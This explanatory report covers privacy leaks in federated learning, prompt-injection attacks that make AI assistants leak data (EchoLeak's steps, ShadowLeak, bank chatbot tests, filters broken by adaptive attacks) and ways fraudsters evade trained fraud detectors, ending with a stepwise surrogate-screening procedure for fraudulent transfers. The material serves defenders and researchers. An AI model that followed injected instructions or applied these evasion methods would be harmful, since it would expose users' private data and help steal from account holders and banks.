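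### Does federated learning close the leak?

Several banks could catch more fraud by training one detector together, but they may be unable or unwilling to pool their customers' records. In federated learning, each bank trains the shared model on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averages them and returns the updated model. This avoids creating one large store of records for thieves to target, but the weight changes can still reveal information about customers because each bank computes them from its records.

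In a logistic regression, the server can recover a single payment exactly from the changes that payment makes to the model. The change to each weight is proportional to the model's error multiplied by that feature, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. For example, the two-feature detector that an attacker could copy with three queries gave a fraud probability of 0.80 to a $600 payment after three others. If that payment turns out to be fraudulent, the error is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20. With the amount in hundreds of dollars, the changes to the two weights and the constant are in the ratio −1.2 to −0.6 to −0.20. Dividing the first two by the third gives 6 and 3, which are the amount in hundreds of dollars and the number of earlier payments.

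In practice a bank would combine many payments in each update, so the same division would give only a weighted average of them. But the payments that the model got most wrong have the most weight, and in a fraud detector these include the frauds it missed. Cryptography can hide each bank's update so that the server can compute only the total. However, every participating bank still receives the finished model in full and can use it to test whether particular customers of other banks were in the training data. Researchers have also demonstrated property inference in federated learning, according to NIST.

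Banks can add differential privacy to federated training, with the drawback already described. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) did this with heart-disease data in which about 17% of patients were at high risk. The model found 78% of those patients at an ε of about 13.4, and 65% at the more private setting of about 6.6. Both ε values are too high for a strong formal privacy guarantee. Frauds are also far rarer among payments than high-risk patients were in this dataset. A group of banks would have more training records, which should reduce the loss in detection, but before relying on the private model they would need to measure how many extra frauds it missed.

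## How can an AI assistant be made to leak the data it can reach?

A language model can leak documents that were never in its training data. Companies connect models to mailboxes, shared files and customer records so that an assistant can consult them when it answers. An outsider can sometimes extract that material without stealing a password or finding an open database. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider writes text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction.

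### Instructions and data in one stream

When a user asks such an assistant a question, ordinary software searches the connected sources for relevant passages. It then joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the passages into one long text, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model is trained to follow instructions in everyday language, and it cannot reliably distinguish the developer's sentences from those in a stranger's email.

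In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

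Indirect injection, through material that the model reads, threatens private data more than direct injection by a user does, because the assistant acts with the permissions of the employee using it, and the attacker may have none. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without ever logging in to the recruiter's system, hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's assistant to approve it.

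### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that a leak needs private data the assistant can access, untrusted text through which an attacker can give it instructions, and a way to send data out. Without a way out, whatever the assistant collects stays in a conversation that only the user can see. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but each removal has a drawback, as the table shows for a bank's assistant.

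| What the bank removes | How | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant reads only public product information | Help with their own accounts |
| Untrusted text | It ignores payment references, attachments and outside emails | Searches by what the payer wrote, help with invoices |
| A way out | It cannot show links or images, open web pages or send messages | Web search, links to sources, automatic replies |

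Developers usually prevent these leaks by blocking the route through which data leaves the system. Willison lists 14 cases in commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly in this way. After such a fix, the model may still follow an outsider's instructions, but it can no longer send the data out.

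It is hard to find every route by which data can leave, however. A web address can contain data, so an assistant can leak it by loading an image or offering a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* describes a less obvious route that OpenAI closed in February 2026. ChatGPT ran code in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but could still look up the addresses of websites. Researchers at the security company Check Point hid data in those lookups. The victim had to paste in the malicious prompt, and it is unknown whether any criminal used the method.

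The victim's employer may also be unable to see the data leaving. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used an email with invisible instructions to make the agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in any log on the user's computer or company network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no evidence of real victims.

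Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting several tools to one assistant. Willison mentions a single GitHub connector that met all three conditions because it could read public messages from anyone, read private code and publish changes.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal this material by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account of how it worked:

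1. The attacker wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and did not mention AI. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. The email was long and covered many everyday office topics. Copilot's search was therefore likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about any of them.
3. Copilot read the email alongside internal material. Following the instructions, it picked out the most sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
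4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but this filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Teams service, would fetch any address it received. It passed the request to the attacker's server, along with the stolen data.

The email also included an instruction not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and the files it had retrieved. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack.

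Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it high, at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

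EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click from the victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in commercial use, but this is too broad, since Willison's list includes earlier cases. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant gather inbox data and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), in August 2026 Microsoft patched a later Copilot flaw, found by the security company Varonis, that let a specially written link start a prompt without the user's consent and send out data.

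### Two banks' assistants

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar attack on an unnamed business bank. The researchers were customers of the bank, whose new chatbot could look up payments and add payees. They found that the chatbot's answers could contain working web code, which the customer's browser then ran. Outsiders could exploit this old flaw, called cross-site scripting, through prompt injection.

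The researchers hid instructions and code in a PDF as white text on a white background. When a customer uploaded the PDF and asked the chatbot to add the payee named in it, the code ran inside the customer's banking session. In the demonstration, the code only read the customer's email address and sent it to an outside server. The code could have done much more, and the bank's additional identity check was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

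The researchers also put the code in the references of two one-cent transfers. Bank transfers do not accept some of the characters that web code needs, but the chatbot could convert a spelled-out version back into code. The test only partly proved that this route works, because they repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank at first thought it could affect only the person typing, but fixed it on 15 July, less than three hours after acknowledging the report. The website now appears to display the chatbot's answers as plain text. As in most of Willison's cases, the bank blocked the route by which data could leave, but a stranger's text can still reach the model.

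Blocking the technical routes by which data can leave may not be enough if an attacker can use the assistant to persuade the user to hand over the data. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested another European bank's assistant by sending a customer one or two cents with instructions for the assistant in the transfer description. When the customer asked about recent payments, the assistant showed a fake request to log in again. The request appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, which would make it more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The bank's filters missed the instructions because they looked like ordinary payment data. Blue41 says it and the bank later confirmed that a fix worked.

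Anyone who knows an account number can make a small transfer to it and write text in the payment reference. A bank that gives its fraud investigators an assistant to summarise suspicious payments should therefore remember that the suspects wrote some of the text the assistant will read.

### Documents the user may not open

An assistant can also leak data without any attacker. To make documents searchable, a company splits them into passages and stores these in an index, often using an account that can read everything. If the assistant then searches the whole index with its own permissions instead of the user's, a trainee who asks about pay may get an answer from the directors' salary file.

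A permission check at retrieval prevents this:

1. The index stores each passage with a list of the people and groups who may open the original document.
2. When someone asks a question, the software identifies them from their log-in and ignores any claim they make in the conversation.
3. It searches only the passages that this person may open, and gives the model nothing else.

Telling the model to keep the salary file secret is a poor substitute for checking the user's permissions, because the model has already read the file and a user may find a question that gets round the instruction. Checking permissions before selecting passages can also leave the model with more to answer from. If the software first picks the ten most relevant passages and then discards eight that the user may not open, the model has to answer from two, although the index may hold plenty of others that the user is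 allowed to see.

The permission lists have to stay up to date. If the index copies permissions once a night, an employee who leaves a team in the morning can still get answers from its files that afternoon. Checking permissions in the original file system for every passage is more accurate but slower. Summaries and saved answers need protection too, and a summary of two files should be visible only to people who may open both.

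Users lose little from these checks, because the withheld answers are ones they had no right to see. But the checks copy any mistakes in the existing permissions. If someone has accidentally shared the salary file with the whole company, the assistant may find it in seconds, even if no employee had thought to look for it.

Permission checks do not stop prompt injection. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could read only what its user could open, and EchoLeak worked within that limit by using the victim's permissions. The checks still reduce the damage, because an attacker who targets a trainee gets only what the trainee can read.

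### Training and filters

Developers can try to make the model ignore injected instructions. The easiest method is to add wording to the prompt, such as markers that show which text to trust. They can also train the model on examples of attacks, or use a separate classifier to filter out suspicious text before the model reads it. All of these defences rely on a model to recognise an attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their main automated method for prompt injection used a program that wrote a text, checked the system's response and revised the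 text until it worked. The table gives results for the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% of cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
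| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based methods. A buyer relying on those figures alone would have badly overestimated the protection.

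An ordinary criminal would probably succeed less often than these adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and when attacking filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal emailing a company gets no such feedback. But people also broke the defences with less information. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

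Filters block some harmless text, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters did this more often than the other defences. If an assistant reads 10,000 messages a day and its filter has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will miss about 100 harmless messages daily. A stricter filter catches more attacks but hides more of the user's own mail. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents may also ignore ones that the user wants it to follow, such as the steps in a manual. MELON runs the model a second time for each check, which adds delay and expense. Prompt wording is a weak defence, but it may be worth keeping because it adds almost no expense.

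Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. Willison is more doubtful about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

More recent models resist most individual attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack.

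These figures cannot be compared with those in the table, because the competition counted single attempts, while Nasr and colleagues let their program keep trying. If every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of getting through, compared with 8 attempts at 8.5%. That is a real improvement, but emails are easy to send in large numbers. Attempts are also not really independent. Some strategies in the competition worked across many tasks and several families of models, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

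Developers have since replaced both of those models. Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions with AI developers and government institutes, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also launched a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on complete commercial agents. The results should be a better guide to the security of the products companies buy.

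### Separating instructions from data

A system can also limit what injected text can do, even if the model believes it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design called CaMeL, which uses two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email the total of the latest invoice to an accountant:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan to find the invoice, read the total and send it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
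2. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the total. It cannot send emails or use any other tool.
3. The program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the program checks a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an outside document.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, the quarantined model cannot do so and the plan does not change. An instruction in the invoice could still make that model return a false total, so the design protects the user's data better than the accuracy of the answer.

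*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with "comparable" performance on the users' tasks. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke separates instructions from data as CaMeL does, so their results do not count against it. They are still a good reason to test CaMeL against attackers who know its rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in CaMeL's plans, which are written in a restricted form of the Python programming language. Some of Python's features make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

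Separation makes an assistant less flexible. It suits requests that the privileged model can plan in advance, but not requests like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the next step depends on what outsiders have written. Someone also has to write the rules. If they are too loose, data can leak, and if they are too strict, the assistant will keep refusing or asking for approval. Reddy and Gujral argue that even a simple separation, in which Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, would have stopped EchoLeak, but Copilot would then have missed some useful information.

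David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, a simpler rule that comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a bank's chatbot that had just read a stranger's payment reference could summarise the payment but could not add a payee or show a link. The customer would have to add the payee on a separate screen that the model cannot change, which would take a little longer, and the chatbot would lose one of the features the bank introduced it for.

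## How does a fraud detector work, and what can a fraudster change?

A fraud detector, like a bank's chatbot, has to accept data from strangers. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* reports about 17 million fraudulent payments in 2024 on cards issued in the European Economic Area, out of 111 billion card payments. The fraudulent payments averaged €76 each and totalled €1.3 billion. Fraud across all types of payment reached €4.2 billion, 17% more than in 2023. Online and other remote payments made up 18% of card payments but about 83% of card fraud.

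### One payment through the system

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a €480 phone from an online shop at three in the morning. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe five layers of checks that such a payment meets:

1. The terminal or payment page checks the basics, such as whether the card is active and has enough money behind it.
2. Blocking rules refuse obvious frauds. Investigators write these by hand, using only the details that arrive with the payment. One might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website.
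3. Scoring rules, also handwritten, compare the payment with earlier ones. One might give a score of 0.95 if the card was on another continent less than an hour ago.
4. A trained model estimates the probability of fraud.
5. Investigators look at the most suspicious payments, phone the cardholders and block any card that a thief has used.

Raw features are details that arrive with the payment or describe the card and the shop, such as the amount, the time, the shop's country and the brand of card. The system computes aggregated features from past payments. For example, if the card's owner made 20 payments totalling €800 in the last 30 days, the average is €40 and the phone costs 12 times as much. The system can compute similar figures for the shop, such as the share of its recent payments that turned out to be fraudulent. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*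 (2026) describes a European retail bank's detector with 87 features, including the number and total value of a card's payments over the past hour, day and week.

Many detectors compute the score with gradient-boosted trees. Training builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. For the phone purchase, a very simple model might start from log-odds of −6.4, which corresponds to a fraud rate of 0.17%. One tree adds 2.9 because the amount is far above the card's average, another adds 1.8 because the shop has had recent frauds, and a third adds 0.6 for the hour. The total is −1.1, which corresponds to a fraud probability of about 25%. Real models add up hundreds of trees, most of which combine several conditions.

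What a model can prevent depends on when it runs. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a design in which the bank authorises any payment that passes the blocking rules, and the model scores it afterwards. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains that this can still get the card blocked before the next fraud, but the thief keeps whatever the first payment bought. Some newer systems run the model before deciding whether to authorise the payment. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the payments company Ant International. The system has 250 milliseconds to collect the features, compute a score, apply the rules and return a decision.

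A threshold turns the score into a decision. Companies often set it by how many customers they are willing to disturb. Ant International, for example, allows its detector to intervene in 0.5% of payments. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) sets its threshold from a limit on false alarms and recalculates it from recent scores as traffic changes. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators, who can check only a few alerts a day, may start ignoring alerts if too many prove false.

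### Late labels and concept drift

A bank finds out slowly which payments were fraudulent. Investigators label the few they check, and cardholders dispute others, sometimes weeks later when they read their statements. After a set period, perhaps a month, the bank assumes that every undisputed payment was legitimate. Unnoticed fraud therefore enters the training data labelled as legitimate.

The bank has to keep retraining its model because of concept drift, a change over time in the patterns the model was trained to recognise. Customers take up new habits, and fraudsters change tactics when the old ones stop working. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that companies usually update the model at the end of each day. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a slower schedule. It retrains a boosted-tree model with more than 100 features every month and leaves out the newest payments until their labels have had time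 to arrive.

The delay in labelling helps a fraudster with a new tactic. For the first month, almost the only labelled examples of it in the training data are those that investigators find, and investigators mostly look at payments with high scores. If the current model gives the new frauds low scores, few get an early label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues propose training one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the older, more complete ones, then combining their scores. They found this effective in tests on more than 75 million online card payments over three years.

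### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,360 | 340 | 1,700 |
| Honest | 4,992 | 993,308 | 998,300 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches, here 1,360 out of 1,700, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 1,360 out of 6,352, or about 21%. Accuracy is the share of all payments that the detector classifies correctly, here 99.47%.

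If fraudsters learn to evade the detector and it catches only half as many frauds, recall falls to 40% and precision to 12%, but accuracy falls only to 99.40%. A detector that approved every payment would have a higher accuracy, 99.83%, because honest payments far outnumber frauds. The number of missed frauds triples, from 340 to 1,020. At the European average of €76 per fraud, the loss rises from about €26,000 to €78,000.

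Precision also depends heavily on how common fraud is. The table keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate but uses the fraud rates that the EBA and ECB report for 2024.

| Payments | Fraud rate | Frauds caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.17% | 1,360 | 4,992 | 21% |
| Remote card payments | 0.068% | 544 | 4,997 | 10% |
| All card payments | 0.015% | 120 | 4,999 | 2% |

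To reach 21% precision in the last row, the bank would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.04% without losing any recall. The official rates count only frauds that went through, so the share of fraud among attempted payments is higher, but the difference can't be calculated from these figures.

A recall of 80% is also high for a live system. In a trial on Ant International's platform between June and August 2026, Han and colleagues measured the share of risky payments that fell within the 0.5% of payments each model scored highest. By the company's own figures, this share was 7.4% for its boosted trees, 16.5% for a neural network it already used and 29.8% for its new model. On an artificial dataset made by IBM, the new model found 83% of frauds in its top 0.5% of payments, so a good result on artificial payments may be a poor guide to performance on a live platform.

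**PR-AUC.** Precision and recall both change with the threshold. A stricter one usually raises precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, PR-AUC, is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model ranks frauds above honest payments. A common way to calculate it is average precision:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall when the detector flags the n highest-scoring payments. Suppose there are five payments and the two frauds rank first and third. Recall rises by a half at each fraud, and precision at those points is 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. If the second fraudster manages to push that payment down to fifth place, precision there is 2/5 and the average falls to 0.70.

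A model that ranked payments at random would have a PR-AUC of about the fraud rate, or 0.0017 in the worked example. The more familiar AUC is the probability that a random fraud ranks above a random honest payment. It can be high when PR-AUC is low. On the IBM data, one model that Han and colleagues compared had an AUC of 0.957 but an average precision of only 0.07. However, PR-AUC covers the whole ranking, including payments that no bank has the staff to check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count the frauds among the alerts that investigators can check in a day.

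### What the fraudster controls, knows and cannot see

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, set out a threat model for someone using stolen cards. They divide the features of a payment into three groups:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The fraudster controls the features in x_c, which include the amount. The fraudster knows the features in x_k, such as the card's number and brand, but can't change them. The features in x_u are hidden from the fraudster, and include the card's past payments and how much fraud the shop has had lately. A payment succeeds only if both the rules and the model accept it.

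The phone purchase shows how much the hidden features matter. If the thief spent €80 instead of €480, the tree that compares the amount with the card's average might subtract 0.2 instead of adding 2.9, which would lower the fraud probability from 25% to 1.5%. A €480 payment might get the same low score on a card whose owner usually spends €240. The thief can choose the amount but doesn't know how much each card's owner usually spends.

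Lunghi and colleagues assume that fraudsters know how the detector computes its features, but not the model's weights or the history of each card. Security researchers usually assume more, namely that an attacker will eventually learn every secret of a system. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a skilled attacker could obtain both the weights and the histories, but not for enough cards to threaten the whole system, and that retraining keeps changing the weights. They cite earlier work which found that the owner's habits do not seem to influence a fraudster's first payment on a newly stolen card. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025), which used industrial data, also found that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal. These findings are good evidence about recent fraudsters, but they cannot rule out better-informed ones.

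### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

Most research on evasion concerns images, and its methods do not carry over easily to fraud detection. An attack on an image classifier typically changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A fraudster does not need to be so subtle, because hardly anyone looks at a payment with a low score. The payment can be out of character for the customer, such as a third lawnmower in a week, as long as it passes the rules and the model. The cardholder may spot it later on a statement, after the goods have gone.

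Someone attacking an image classifier can also practise by sending it many trial images before using the finished one. A fraudster can query the detector only by attempting a fraud. If the detector flags 80% of attempts and the bank blocks every flagged card, an attack that needs 1,000 queries uses up 800 cards. The other 200 attempts make money, so the fraudster must choose between trying new patterns and repeating one that works. The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* automates this choice.

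Blocking cards is a strong defence, but it also makes evasion more profitable. Suppose a thief keeps using a card until the detector flags a payment, each payment is equally likely to be flagged, and the money never runs out. At a recall of 80%, the thief makes an average of 0.25 successful payments per card (0.2 ÷ 0.8). At 40%, the average is six times as high, at 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), although the same fall in recall lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points.

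The answers to these queries are unreliable too. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bank may accept a payment and block the card later, after an investigator has reviewed the payment. The fraudster therefore cannot tell straight away whether the pattern worked. Retraining may then make a successful pattern useless, although a fast attack could finish before the model changes. Retraining can also give fraudsters a way to influence the model.

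Someone attacking an image classifier can usually set each pixel directly, but a fraudster can only submit a payment, from which the bank computes the model's features. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), an attack that ignored this limit made a model accept a fraudulent payment by shifting features such as V1, V2 and V3 by about 2.2 each, while hardly changing the amount and time. These shifted features are mathematical blends of the original payment details. A real fraudster can set the amount and time but not the blended features.

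An attack program that adjusts each feature separately may produce a combination of values that no payment could have. For example, it could set the number of payments a card made to three in the last hour but only one in the last day, which is impossible because the last day includes the last hour.

### An attacker who can read the victim's history

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) at the Politecnico di Milano assume a much better-informed attacker. This attacker has stolen the victim's log-in details, either by phishing or by infecting the victim's device with a banking Trojan (malware that steals log-ins), and can then read a month of the victim's transactions and make transfers in the victim's name. The money goes to an accomplice's account, so the attacker can choose only the amount and the time.

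An attacker who has the victim's transaction history can calculate the aggregated features and partly control them. Suppose the victim made a transfer at 10:00 and the detector counts transfers in the past hour. A fraudulent transfer at 10:30 would be the second in that hour, but at 11:01 it would be the first. The attacker can also choose an amount that keeps the daily total close to the victim's normal spending. Carminati and colleagues also assume the attacker has an old set of bank transactions, which may come from another bank, to train a surrogate model and test each transfer on it before making the transfer.

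| | Card thief (Lunghi and colleagues) | Attacker with malware (Carminati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must obtain | Stolen or copied cards | Access to each victim's account, a month of history and a set of bank transactions |
| What stays hidden | The card's history, the shop's history and the model's weights | Usually the model's weights and training data |
| Where practice takes place | On the bank's own detector | On a surrogate model |
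| Main cost | Cards blocked while learning | Work on each victim, and finding the data |

Carminati and colleagues think the set of bank transactions is the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain, because banks rarely release such data. Lunghi and colleagues object more to the assumption that the attacker can infect a device with malware, since this is far harder than stealing a card number. They add that many card-fraud detectors also use the shop's history, so the attacker would have to control the shop's terminal as well.

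The two groups partly describe different crimes. The Milan data come from online banking, and the simulated attackers steal between €2,500 and €15,000 per transfer. The EBA and ECB put the average fraudulent credit transfer at €2,155 and the average fraudulent card payment at €76. Infecting a device would make little sense for the average card fraud but could be worthwhile for a transfer. A bank should probably test its card detector against the first attacker and its transfer detector against the second.

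A data breach could weaken that distinction. An intruder who copied a bank's transaction records, or a supplier's copy of them, would have the histories of thousands of cards without infecting any devices, and would also have the data to train a surrogate. Those histories would go out of date as customers kept spending, and the fraudster would still need working card details. Even so, the assumption that histories are too hard to collect on a large scale holds only while the bank and its suppliers keep that data secure.

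## How do fraudsters evade a trained detector?

To evade a detector, a fraudster changes a payment until the model scores it as ordinary, and the change usually costs the fraudster something. Suppose a bank scores card payments, in euros, with this invented formula:

log-odds = −6 + 0.004 × amount + 2 (if the country is new to the card) + 1.5 (if it is night) + 0.8 × payments in the last hour

A thief abroad tries to spend €900 at night after making two other payments within the hour. The log-odds of fraud are −6 + 3.6 + 2 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 2.7, which is a probability of 94%. If the thief instead spends €400 by day, with no other payment in the past hour, the log-odds are −2.4 and the probability is 8%. A bank that flags everything above 10% would let this payment through, but the thief would spend €500 less.

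Waiting for daylight and a quiet hour cost no money and lowered the log-odds by 3.1, while spending less lowered them by only 2.0. A thief who knew the formula could have spent up to about €450 and stayed under 10%. Thieves who don't know it have to find that limit by practising on a copy of the model, imitating honest customers or trying out cards on the bank itself.

### Gradient attacks

A model's gradient shows how quickly its output changes as each feature changes. In the invented detector, the gradient of the log-odds is simply the four weights. In a neural network it differs from payment to payment, but anyone who has the network's weights can calculate it. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes one change to every feature at once:

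x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of features, y the true label (fraud), θ the model's weights and J its loss. The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each feature moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and corrects the result after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π_S(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

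The step size is α, and S is the set of payments the attacker is allowed to make. The projection Π_S replaces any payment outside S with the nearest one inside it. The table applies this to the €900 payment, with α = 1 and the amount in hundreds of euros. The projection keeps the original country, because the thief can't change it, and stops the number of earlier payments from falling below zero.

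| Step | Amount | Payments in the last hour | Time | Fraud probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €900 | 2 | Night | 94% |
| 1 | €800 | 1 | Day | 50% |
| 2 | €700 | 0 | Day | 23% |
| 3 | €600 | 0 | Day | 17% |
| 4 | €500 | 0 | Day | 12% |
| 5 | €400 | 0 | Day | 8% |

In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the single-step and repeated versions as separate types. They note that the repeated version can satisfy constraints specific to finance, such as accounting identities.

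*Foe for Fraud* used the single-step attack on a logistic regression. The data were 284,807 real card payments from 2013, of which 492 were frauds. With ε = 2.2, the attack cut the model's recall from 92% to 56%. Larger shifts had no further effect, although in a logistic regression a larger shift in the right direction should lower the score further. The paper suggests that large shifts may carry a payment past the region where they affect its classification, but rounding seems a more likely cause. When the predicted probability of fraud is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the calculated gradient is zero and the attack changes nothing. If so, a small fix to the program would have pushed recall well below 56%.

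Decision trees have no useful gradient because their scores move in jumps, so Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, used three attacks that need only the model's outputs. They trained boosted trees on 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. At first all three attacks failed every time, because they came from image recognition and stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, whereas this model rejected anything above 0.192. With the correct threshold, the attacks succeeded on every application the researchers tried.

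However, many of the altered applications contained values that were impossible for their field, such as a negative count. Such values made up 87% of the changes in one attack. The researchers then adjusted the attacks to correct these values and leave alone four fields that an applicant could not change, including age and credit history. The success rate stayed at 100%. Changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered one application's score from 0.275 to 0.127, which was enough for it to pass.

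These were loan applications, where the applicant fills in most of the fields. But a card thief can't directly set the bank's aggregated features. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2025) also describes this difficulty.

### Practising on a surrogate

Few fraudsters will have the weights of the bank's detector, so most would have to design payments that evade a surrogate model and hope that the same payments evade the bank's detector. An attack that works on a model it was not designed for is said to transfer.

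Published estimates of how often frauds altered to fool one model also fool another vary widely. In *Foe for Fraud*, a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, accepted 34 of the 36 altered frauds (94%) that had fooled the logistic regression. Carminati and colleagues used a gradient attack that fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time but transferred to a random forest only 16.1% of the time. In both tests the two models had learned from the same data, which should make transfer easier. The results may differ because of the features, or because of how far the attacks moved them. The attack in *Foe for Fraud* moved some features very far, including one from −0.15 to −2.35.

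For their main experiment, Carminati and colleagues dropped gradients and used the surrogate only to screen real transfers. The attacker, who can see the victim's history, proceeds as follows:

1. List promising times for a transfer. These fall just after one of the victim's own transfers, or just after that transfer has dropped out of the past hour, day, week or month.
2. Choose an amount and calculate the features that the bank would compute for a transfer at each time.
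3. Score each candidate on the surrogate and discard any that it calls fraud.
4. Make the remaining transfers from the victim's account.

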